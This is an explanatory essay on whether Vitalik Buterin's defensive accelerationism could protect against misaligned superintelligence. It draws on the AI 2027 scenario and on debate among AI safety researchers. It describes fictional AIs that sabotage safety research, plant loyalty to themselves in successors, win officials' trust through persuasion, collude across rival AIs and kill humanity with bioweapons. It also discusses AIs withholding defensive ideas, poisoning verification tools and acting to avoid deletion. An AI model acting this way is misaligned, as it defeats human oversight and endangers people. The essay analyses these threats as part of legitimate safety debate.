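# Whether decentralized defense can protect against misaligned superintelligence

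## What decentralized defense and misaligned superintelligence mean

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal to make the world safer by speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack and spread power instead of concentrating it. Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the blockchain Ethereum, set it out in November 2023. Its supporters hope to reduce many dangers, including pandemics, hacking, war and dictatorship. Buterin and researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, disagree about whether d/acc would also protect people from an AI that is far smarter than humans and has goals of its own.

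### Buterin's proposal

Fortune (2023) described Buterin's first essay on the subject, *My techno-optimism*, as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued for building technology quickly and trusting markets to do it. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he argued that some inventions make attacks easier while others make them easier to withstand, and he doubted that the profit motive alone would lead people to develop the protective ones.

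He divided defensive technology into four fields. Physical defense includes missile shields, but he cared more about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, because he expected broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts would. Biological defense means clean indoor air, early detection of new diseases, and vaccines that local laboratories can make. Cyber defense protects computers and accounts, for instance by isolating programs from one another or proving mathematically that code does what its programmers intended. Information defense helps people work out what is true. He praised the example of Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post once users from different political camps approve it. The cyber and information fields differ in how easily reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. Everyone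 can see that a thief who empties a digital wallet is in the wrong, but people may disagree about a misleading political post.

The other half of the idea, decentralization, concerns who holds the defenses. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin called for technologies that favor defense without giving central authorities more power, and argued that each aim helps the other. In his view, free communities can survive where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but he expected easy attack to lead to fighting that ends in rule by the strongest. He also distrusted central protectors because they make mistakes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. So he wanted safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

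To show the parts working together, he imagined a pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists identify the sequence of a new virus, people can download an update that lets a pocket air tester recognize it. Filters and ventilation have already slowed the spread, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. This brings the average number of new infections per case below one, and two months later the outbreak is over. Measures like these are a form of hardening, which means making computers, bodies, buildings and institutions harder to harm, whoever the attacker is. A filter removes a virus from the air whether the virus came from a bat or an AI-controlled laboratory.

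Buterin placed d/acc among several rival camps. Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, favor faster technology of nearly every kind, and he thought they had no answer if attack turned out to be easier than defense. Some would accept central surveillance in exchange for safety. Others would slow technology down in general, but he objected that growth has done people enormous good and that whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He later made a partial exception for AI. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) uses his more recent phrase, "sanctuary technology", for systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

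### Misuse, misalignment and takeover

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. It can do harm even if everyone who uses it means well. This distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses an AI to do harm that they could not have done alone.

The problem can arise because developers train a modern AI, a large neural network, by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals in code. They then have to guess from its behavior what it has learned. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a nearly month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes one way this could go wrong. The company in the scenario trains its systems mostly to succeed at hard tasks, with a little training in honesty. Outside the narrow areas where someone can check the answer,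 graders cannot tell an honest report from one that only looks honest, so the training rewards both. An early system, Agent-3, flatters users and covers up failed experiments but does not plot against anyone. Its successor, Agent-4, is what the scenario calls adversarially misaligned: it understands that its aims differ from the company's, and it works against the company to achieve them.

The same story also includes misuse. The company releases a cheaper system, Agent-3-mini, and an outside tester retrains it on public data about biological weapons. The retrained system can give amateurs detailed instructions for designing one. The remedies in that case are to keep the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI, which anyone with a copy can run) away from terrorists and to train the system to refuse to help them. Neither remedy works against Agent-4, because it runs in the company's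 own data centers, takes no orders from criminals, and keeps its makers' trust by doing most of what they ask.

The AI in the d/acc debate is also a superintelligence, meaning it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and invention. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, by force or otherwise. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. In *AI 2027* it lasts nine months, from March 2027, when an AI can do the work of the best human programmer, to December, when another is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress accelerates. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so defenders might have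 anywhere from less than two months to nearly four years to respond.

### A gap Buterin admitted himself

Late in the 2023 essay, Buterin wrote that his four fields did not yet address superintelligent AI, and he turned to other ideas about it, chiefly that people should build AI as tools that extend their own thinking. Earlier in the essay, he had granted that a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors, whereas a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic would leave some islands of civilization. His reason is a common one in AI safety, called instrumental convergence: almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so an AI with almost any goal has some motive to take the resources and remove the people.

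In *d/acc*, Buterin conceded that the two parts of the first essay had felt disconnected, a plan for a safer world followed by unrelated thoughts about superintelligence. The criticism he found most compelling came from the AI safety community. If strong AI were half a century away, the critics argued, people could build all the good defenses first. But artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches human experts at most intellectual work) seemed more like three years away, with superintelligence another three years after that. On that schedule, they said, speeding up beneficial technology would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow down dangerous technology through regulation strong enough to upset powerful people. Buterin accepted that he had offered no strategy for this beyond vague appeals. He then proposed legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak,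 a standby mechanism for cutting the world's AI computing power.

He still saw a role for the defensive fields and matched one to each of three ways an AI might take over the world. It might hack computers, which calls for cyber defense, create a plague, which calls for biological defense, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, which calls for information defense. This matching may be too neat. The critics' complaint about time also leaves open whether the defenses would work once built. Even with an extra forty years to prepare, defenses that stop human attackers might not stop a superintelligence.

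### The race ending

Much of the argument since has been about one story, *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025 with two endings. Buterin used the darker "race" ending as his test case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025).

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI system to help build the next. Chinese government spies steal one of the systems in early 2027, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, uses the stolen copy and stays a few months behind. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about fifty times as fast. Agent-4's drives are essentially to continue its research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it gives human preferences little weight. Agent-4 does not try to escape. OpenBrain is going to have it design the next system, Agent-5, and Agent-4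 plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

Researchers catch it, more or less. They find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves its work on some safety research, which suggests that it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also light up for deception and takeover. But each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation, DeepCent is two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. (In the other ending the company slows down, and humans stay in control.)

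In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in November 2027. Agent-5 is designed with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and it mostly follows the rules. It gains more authority by giving officials excellent advice and reasons to believe it is trustworthy, as they already hoped. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately gave it no power to hypnotize people, and wrote that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

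In the scenario, the misaligned American AI directs the rapid construction of factories and robots during 2028, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million new robots a month. The American military uses the AI in weapons and planning because China is arming too. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems secretly make a deal with each other. In 2029 the two countries make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a successor, Consensus-1. The public believes Consensus-1 will serve everyone, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it.

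In mid-2030, because people are in the way of its expansion, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Yet Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance of human control at December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. This timing is a problem for d/acc, because better filters and faster vaccines might blunt the attack but would not affect the votes, contracts and treaties through which people hand over control beforehand.

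A scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they compared predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They still described concrete events, partly so that others could point out errors in the scenario.

The title *AI 2027* also suggests more confidence about dates than its forecasters had. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for general readers, advised treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case (*Introducing AI 2027*, 2025). *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, gives Kokotajlo's median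 for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. By January 2026, these had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. The forecasts then began to shorten again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

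In late 2026, AI systems already work as agents that plan and act toward a goal over many steps with little human input. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They are weaker at open-ended work that nobody can easily check, so they are not yet superintelligent. The methods for aligning and monitoring them are imperfect.

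## The objection: defenses built for human attackers fail against a smarter one

Critics of d/acc mostly accept that Buterin's defenses could stop the attacks he describes. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong repost of Buterin's essay with comments, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could, with careful preparation, foil any particular plan, even the bioweapons in his own scenario. He doubted that such a company would exist. The wider objection combines five arguments, some much stronger than others.

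### Attackers who are many, fast and patient

Much of ordinary security depends on rarely stated facts about criminals. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do usually have little money, need years to learn the skills and fear prison. Buterin wants defenders to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo answered that sometimes there is no choice but to hunt them, and that societies catch murderers because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible.

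An AI no cleverer than a person might still lack the usual human limits. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell, supposed that the first AI able to do anything a remote worker can do takes 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power that trained it could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

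These inputs come from Karnofsky's simplified version of a speculative forecasting model, but the argument holds even if they are far off. A tenth as many copies would still be 30 million skilled workers, and he assumes they share an aim. He also expects AIs to act like people planning a revolution, who avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they can win together. While they waited, companies would give them more work and more access. They could also recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property, which would look to the authorities like ordinary business.

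Speed widens the gap. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, compares superintelligence to, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. In a week, each could do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that waiting for experiments would keep their work from speeding up as much as their thinking. It expects the AI to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because every real test is expensive.

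Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubted that intelligence turns into power so easily. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) A Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because their society has accumulated other people's discoveries. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. An AI somewhat smarter than a person would speed up such a project but not replace it. Its owners would probably keep what it earned, and they could limit what it was allowed to do.

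This is a good answer to stories about a single brilliant AI. It is weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workers three thousand to one. Grace herself also guessed that AIs would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. Her point about permission is harder to dismiss, since AIs without property or legal standing would start from a weak position. Karnofsky replies that companies will give AIs access because doing so is profitable.

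Well-behaved AIs defending humans might still be at a disadvantage against an out-of-control AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that careful owners would require their AIs to follow laws and norms and get human approval, while an out-of-control AI could ignore these constraints. He also doubted that governments or companies would authorize the drastic measures that might stop such an AI in advance.

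The argument from numbers weakens the case for policing more than the case for hardening, because hardening doesn't depend on the attacker fearing prison. But people decide how many filters to install and how closely to inspect code based on the attackers they expect, and precautions that would stop a few dozen extremists may not stop millions of skilled AIs working around the clock.

### The route nobody defended

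Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* considered the scenario's weapons one at a time and argued that none guarantees the AI a win. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected under Kokotajlo's repost that the method a superintelligence chose would probably be better than any specific plan people can come up with. Showing that the named plans might fail is therefore only weak evidence that the AI's own plan would fail. MIRI similarly argues that people could foresee a hundred new kinds of attack and still miss most of the possibilities, while an AI could prepare many attacks at once and need only one to work.

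Having many routes helps an attacker even if each one is unlikely to work. If an attacker has twenty independent routes and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real routes are rarely independent, though. The same backup power supply helps against several kinds of attack, and a failed attempt warns the defenders. Buterin also thinks that an AI already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

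A defense can itself become a route of attack. Viliam, a commenter on the repost, imagined an AI that invents an unusual virus and then produces filters that stop every virus except that one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, makes the more general point that someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not know why cold air comes out, because it depends on physical laws that nobody had yet discovered. He thinks people today are about that ignorant of human minds.

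The obvious complaint is that nobody can test a claim that the AI "will think of something". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a broader version of this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The paper asks for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, and says that the book lacks the evidence its title promises. Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that predicting a better outcome from the same powerful AI is no more testable.

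If no defense could ever count as evidence against the objection, the objection can't help anyone decide which defense to build first. Its supporters can still reasonably argue that an outcome is sometimes predictable even when the moves leading to it are not. For example, a beginner playing against the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will win, but not how.

Chess also offers a rough test of how far resources can make up for lower intelligence. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated the chance of beating Stockfish from an even start at 1 in 1.3 million, then asked how many pieces the program would have to give up to make the contest fair. Stockfish did not win reliably without its queen, and titotal concluded that a large enough material advantage can defeat a far better player. Developers later trained a version of another program, Leela, to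 play with missing pieces. It does far better than Stockfish without a queen and can beat grandmasters from handicapped starts. A head start in resources still helps the weaker side, but Leela's results show that it helps less than the Stockfish experiment suggested.

The real world is messier than a chessboard, which may limit an intelligent attacker as much as it confuses the defenders. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argued that greater intelligence pays off only on average over a long time, whereas a struggle for world domination is a single event. Even a much smarter meteorologist, the commenter wrote, would find it hard to predict the weather a year from now any better than the commenter could. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI answered this kind of argument by saying that fast control can substitute for good prediction. The superheated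 gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet fast systems that are not very smart hold it in place by constantly correcting it.

Grace asks how much room each task leaves to improve on human performance. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a careful adult, and a superintelligence could not make a fork twice as good as today's. But most of the ways an AI might take over are contests, in which a competitor gains from any edge over the opponent.

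A mathematical proof can set a firmer limit. If someone correctly proves that a program never reveals a certain key, no intelligence can find an input that makes the program reveal it. But the proof covers only the program as modeled and the property as stated. An attacker can still target the chip that runs the program, target an employee who knows the password, or exploit a requirement that nobody wrote down. So the best response to Demski is to block whole classes of attack instead of guessing at individual ones, as a proof does for some software and a filter does for most airborne particles. His argument still applies to attacks outside those classes.

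### Defenses designed by the attacker

Demski also asked who would invent the defenses. In *AI 2027*, the best AIs do the important research and are all on the same side. They could fail to produce any technology that stood in the way of a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Buterin had written that it would be implausible for people in a world that had cured aging to lack wearable devices that make and inject treatments against any infection. Kokotajlo replied that only the misaligned AIs and systems derived from them would be developing such devices, and that they would sabotage the work wherever that served their plans.

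Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, doubted that misaligned AIs could hold back good ideas without being caught. People might notice that an AI had missed an insight it should have had. Its developers might then train it to stop holding back, and perhaps remove the misalignment too.

Kokotajlo thought a misaligned AI could quite safely make a show of funding various d/acc projects while leaving out the ones that would stop it. He compared this to OpenAI. If the company's leaders really cared about preventing concentration of power, he argued, they would be inventing better forms of corporate governance and lobbying to make them compulsory. In his view they are not, but hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that they obviously should.

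Davidson then proposed a test in which the company's employees want good defenses because they do not want to die. They ask the AI for the fifty most promising lines of work and separately ask human experts for fifty. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the company can train the AI not to hold back. He hoped this training would carry over to other tasks. He admitted that the company would probably not go to this much trouble, and that it was unclear how much good the effort would do.

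Kokotajlo applied the same test to OpenAI. If outside experts ranked ideas for keeping the company's power in check, he thought it quite plausible that OpenAI would be pursuing none of their top ten. He saw nobody complaining about this and did not think complaints would work. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replied that this depends on who is complaining. A few nonprofits would achieve little, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a substantial effect, and Finnveden thought a company's control over its own AI was more like the second case. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if everyone at the company wanted d/acc and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried junior employees. Some people at the company would decide the AI was evil, but they could not persuade enough of the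 others, because its behavior would also fit a reasonable AI with slightly different priorities.

So the remaining disagreement was whether the people in charge would be suspicious before they had proof. In *AI 2027* they are not suspicious enough to stop using Agent-4. Davidson's comparison has limits even if the company is suspicious. Human experts can notice a missing idea only if people could have thought of it. Two panels of honest experts would also write different lists, so the company would first have to learn how much disagreement is normal. And a list doesn't show how well the AI would carry out its ideas, since it could propose the right sensor and then design it with a blind spot. The comparison looks most useful for AIs near human level, early in a takeoff, when catching one could still change what happens next.

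People could also use an untrusted AI's work only when they can check it, as with a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Thane Ruthenis, in the same discussion, considered tools that a superintelligence might supply so that people could verify a deal with it, and he expected all of them to be poisoned. He thought even mathematically checkable tools would exploit bugs in the checking software or lead people to misunderstand what the tools do. His confidence is hard to justify in every case, because people could write a small checker in advance, without the AI's help, that has few bugs to exploit. The worry about misunderstanding is more serious, because someone still has to decide what should be proved. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's coauthors on *AI 2027*, argued that the AIs would face a similar difficulty, because they would have to keep people from finding a reliable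 way to test alignment. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but an AI only somewhat above human level might struggle.

None of this applies to defenses that people design and install before AI does most of the research. Kokotajlo agreed that such defenses have more room if superintelligence comes later. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario running to 2035 in which the misaligned AIs win the trust of political and corporate leaders but still cannot take over. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on details such as who builds the tools that help officials resist persuasion. Perhaps nobody could build them until 2028, and by then the AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

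### Learning from failures that people survive

In his 2023 essay, Buterin cited smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer as examples of a hopeful pattern, in which one version of a civilization's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it. But people lived with each of those problems for years while they worked on the solution. After a successful takeover, nobody would be able to build the next version.

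Yudkowsky and Soares put this at the center of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review describes their fear that aligning a superintelligence is a "one-strike-and-you're-out" kind of science. When a test pilot dies, colleagues can study the crash and carry on, but a failed test of a superintelligence could kill the colleagues too. Safer tests may not reveal the problem. MIRI compares them to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power.

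Yudkowsky also doubts that people would build defenses in time even when they could. In a comment on the repost, written before he had read Buterin's essay, he addressed those who expect AI to improve gradually and defensive AI to stay ahead throughout. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions some had developed after long conversations with chatbots. He added that even after Covid-19, the world had not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, let alone invested heavily in fast defenses against the next disaster.

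These examples are evidence that the missing defenses were given low priority, but they do not show that those defenses were technically difficult. Low priority is still a problem for d/acc, which requires people to pay for protection before they have suffered the harm.

A more hopeful possibility is that AIs will try to take over before they are strong enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists several reasons they might. An AI that expects its developers to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may also want something short of world domination, or overestimate its own strength. The paper quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model due for replacement within months may have to act at the first real chance. People would survive some of these attempts and could learn from them.

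Karnofsky expects scattered incidents too, but he does not think they would make the world stop using AI. He also notes that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting quickly. The period in which an attempt is serious enough to alarm people but weak enough to fail could also be short. MIRI recounts that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

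Barnett and his coauthors object that developers have so far made each generation of AI safer by learning from the one before. They have done so, but only with systems that could not have taken over, and the dispute is about how well those lessons carry over to one that could. Hardening the world's defenses helps modestly here, because an AI would have to be more capable before a first failure became one that people could not recover from.

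### Manipulating people and protecting them

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who proposed an early form of digital money, worries that AI may inherently favor attack in at least one field, the manipulation of people. An AI learns most easily when it can measure success. A manipulator can check whether its target has adopted the desired opinion or behavior, and adjust its methods. A protector has no such simple measure, because it has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest argument. Cutting someone off from all contact would keep manipulators away, but it would also stop that person from learning from others.

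Dai also sees an imbalance between simple and complicated goals. An AI with a single simple goal can protect it fairly easily and push it on others, while an AI serving people who are still working out their values has to guard something it cannot fully describe and leave those people free to change their minds.

The imbalance probably varies with the subject. A program that warns about fraudulent links can learn from links that turned out to be fraudulent, so the defender also has a measure of success to improve on. There is no comparable record of which arguments about politics or AI rights have misled people. People have some protection of their own, since they often feel confused when their intuition and explicit reasoning disagree. Dai replies that both can go wrong in the same direction, and cites Nazism and cults as cases where human manipulators caused this without superhuman help.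 Grace describes a less alarming future in which advertising gets much better and resistance to it soon does too.

Dai's argument is about which skill is easier to train, and it doesn't settle how persuasive an AI could become. Also, the AI in *AI 2027* gains much of its authority by giving good advice, and a tool that looks for deception would find little wrong with that advice.

### What the critics recommend

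Kokotajlo wants people to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned. He thinks the world could perhaps tolerate weaker misaligned ones, much as it tolerates some criminals when the police are stronger. He agreed with Buterin that letting a single company or country win the race and rule through its AI is a dangerous plan. He prefers governing AGI development through international coordination, which he thinks could work even if attack is generally easier than defense.

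MIRI thinks alignment is too far from solved for this to be enough. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive response from governments, and they think aligning a superintelligence could take several generations of researchers. They recommend that nobody build one, at least until scientists broadly agree that it would not destroy humanity. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, discussed an agreement between countries in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

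As a first step, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for the most advanced AI projects. They would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who gives the order to stop. MIRI expects more support for this than for an outright ban, because governments could also use the switch in smaller emergencies, such as when bots spread false information during an epidemic. The switch would prevent extinction only if it covered enough of the world's projects and if governments used it soon enough.

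## The reply that everyone else's defenses improve too

Buterin thinks the pessimists assume that only the attacker grows stronger. In *My response to AI 2027*, he points out that even in the ending where humanity dies, the world can cure cancer and aging and upload human minds by 2029. Yet when the attack comes in 2030, its victims seem to have roughly the defenses of 2025. He finds it hard to believe that a world with those technologies would not also have better defenses.

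He does not dispute the scenario's dates, though he expects superintelligence later than 2027, and he leaves aside whether it would be dangerous by default. His argument is conditional and goes roughly as follows:

1. If AI gives one company enormous powers within a few years, slightly weaker AI gives other people powers far beyond today's.
2. Those people can use their AI to build defenses against hacking, disease and manipulation.
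3. Against such defenses, even a much stronger AI could not count on a quick and complete victory.
4. So the leading AI's intelligence does not settle by itself whether it can eliminate everyone else. The answer also depends on what other people build and how closely they follow the leader.

In Buterin's view, people can raise or lower the leading AI's ability to win. He argues that everyone else's defenses would improve too. If by 2030 the most powerful AI can cover woods and farmland with industry and solar panels, he writes, the runner-up could put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He makes a similar argument about software. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies that think 2,400 times as fast as a person. If all of them together could not write code without exploitable flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than Kokotajlo and his coauthors imagine.

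The software argument shows at most that secure code is possible. In the race ending, the AI copies that would write that code are the misaligned AI, which has no reason to give good code to people it plans to get rid of. Buterin's argument works only if somebody else has an AI nearly as capable and that AI serves its users. Most of the dispute is about those two conditions.

### Which attacks the defenses cover

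The table lists Buterin's proposals alongside the routes to takeover in the scenario. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural organisms.

| Route to takeover | Buterin's defense |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Openly available AI that finds bugs or proves code correct, programs that run in isolation, chips that people can verify |
| Plague | Cleaner air, fast detection of infections and new viruses, stronger immune systems |
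| Persuasion | A less uniform media landscape, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and is loyal to its owner |
| Tiny drones and mirror life | A brief remark that these could not win suddenly and that it is easier to see how to defend against them |
| Industrial and military force | None |
| Authority that people hand over | None specific, though a personal AI might warn against it |

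The two gaps at the bottom are closely connected because the handover supplies most of the force. The army that Consensus-1 commands in 2030 consists largely of machines that governments ordered and put under AI control.

Kokotajlo argued that even if a country such as France could protect its power grid and networks from superintelligent hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories, the largest and most advanced in the world. He accepted that Buterin's defenses might prevent the AI from wiping everyone out in a single strike. His gut feeling was that real events would be messier than the scenario, which he and his coauthors had kept simple partly to save words. But he expected the AI to win a longer war too, because by then it would be both more skilled and in a stronger position.

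The two agree on more than their essays' titles suggest. Buterin does not promise that people would win such a war either. He calls an all-out biological conflict with an AI extremely dangerous and hopes to deter one.

### Three preconditions

Buterin writes that his defenses can protect more than a few hobbyists only under three conditions. First, local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, including protection from disease and drones, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, the leading AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defenses and immediately disable them. Third, it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

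He thinks the condition about local control may or may not be met. Some countries have a national police command and others have local forces, but he expects AI to force a rapid reorganization everywhere. Governments might all lazily depend on one supplier, such as the American data-analysis company Palantir, or they might combine open-source technology with locally developed systems. He is more optimistic about hacking than most security experts because he believes defenders will have the advantage in the long run. To counter persuasion, he wants each person who faces a superhuman persuader to have an AI on their side that is only slightly weaker. He adds that equipping politicians, civil servants and key programmers may be enough if everything important happens within one election cycle.

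Defenders need all three of these conditions to hold, but the conditions are likely to fail together because losing one weakens the others. An AI that shapes public opinion could persuade voters to back a single national supplier, whose software would be an easier target for hackers than many different systems.

Finnveden read the condition about local control as Buterin's answer to the problem of military force. If many independent bodies handle security, no single AI commands everything. He doubted that AI police forces could compete with the national military, but he thought the same idea might work inside the military if the government bought AI from several companies for different units. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself in a way that would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He did not expect it to, because doing so would slow the country down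 against China, its leaders had already decided that the AIs were aligned, and the AIs would be superhumanly good at lobbying against it. The last two reasons apply only late in the story, so a government that adopted such a purchasing rule today would have to accept some delay and expense but would not face superhuman lobbying.

### Who would own the second-best AI

Kokotajlo denied that the scenario contradicts itself. The published text does not describe what happens to the smaller AI companies, but Kokotajlo imagined that in 2028 the leading companies buy them, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business. Amazing technologies appear in the scenario in 2028 and 2029, but nearly all come from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent, and once those two make a deal, the rest of the world has no say.

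He had the same objection to the loyal personal AI. In the race ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or a small company might eventually manage it for an AI of roughly human ability, but OpenBrain's systems would be far ahead by then and might sabotage the work through regulation or distractions. DeepCent's AI might be clever enough to check OpenBrain's advice, but it is misaligned too, and American officials would be right not to trust it.

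Kokotajlo also thought that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the weaker one had missed or undermine its countermeasures. He would have been more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the intelligence explosion and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

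Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because a takeover and the spread of new physical infrastructure would both take years. This argument is stronger for attacks that require factories than for attacks that require only software, since an AI could copy a hacking tool in far less than six months. Davidson also pointed out that if Buterin is right, a world where only one company solves alignment is much safer than it would otherwise seem, which is a reason not to merge every company into a single project.

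Buterin himself says that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. *AI 2027* describes such a world. His reply therefore works much better as an argument about how to avoid that situation than as advice to people already in it.

### Buterin's advice to governments

Much of Buterin's advice is meant to keep other groups close behind the leader in AI. Many people oppose open-weight AI, whose weights anyone can download, because they think superintelligence will be safe only if well-intentioned people reach it first. Buterin thinks this attitude is riskier if defense depends on a balance of power, but he does not think openness alone justifies accelerating the most advanced AI. He favors public AI projects, partly so that those who run infrastructure can quickly use new AI abilities for defense.

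He also thinks it is dangerous for American companies to race to beat China. A company or country that wins such a race leaves no one able to resist its AI, even if that AI turns out to be misaligned. He expects political pressure to tie the winner closely to the military, which would make many alignment methods less likely to work. Kokotajlo shares the worry about a single winner and also agreed with him about open-source AI.

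Buterin does not oppose slowing down AI. He considers superintelligence less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thinks the least intrusive and most robust way to slow down is probably some form of treaty on the most advanced hardware. Secure chips would help with this too, since the technology that protects them from hackers can also help inspectors verify compliance. But he sees military-adjacent organizations as the main source of risk and expects them to push hard for exemptions. If they got them, AI progress might continue only within the military, which he thinks could be worse. He also supports rules that make AI companies more transparent, and alignment research except where it ends up making AI more capable.

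Kokotajlo thought his only disagreement with this list might be over protecting targets instead of hunting attackers. Buterin argues against hunting because it normally relies on one dominant power watching everyone. It would not work in a world without such a power, and a powerful AI could seize the surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo also preferred protection where feasible, but wanted to decide case by case. They differ little in practice, because Buterin supports a hardware treaty, which would itself require inspectors to hunt for forbidden data centers and stop whoever runs them.

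### The challenge to write the scenario

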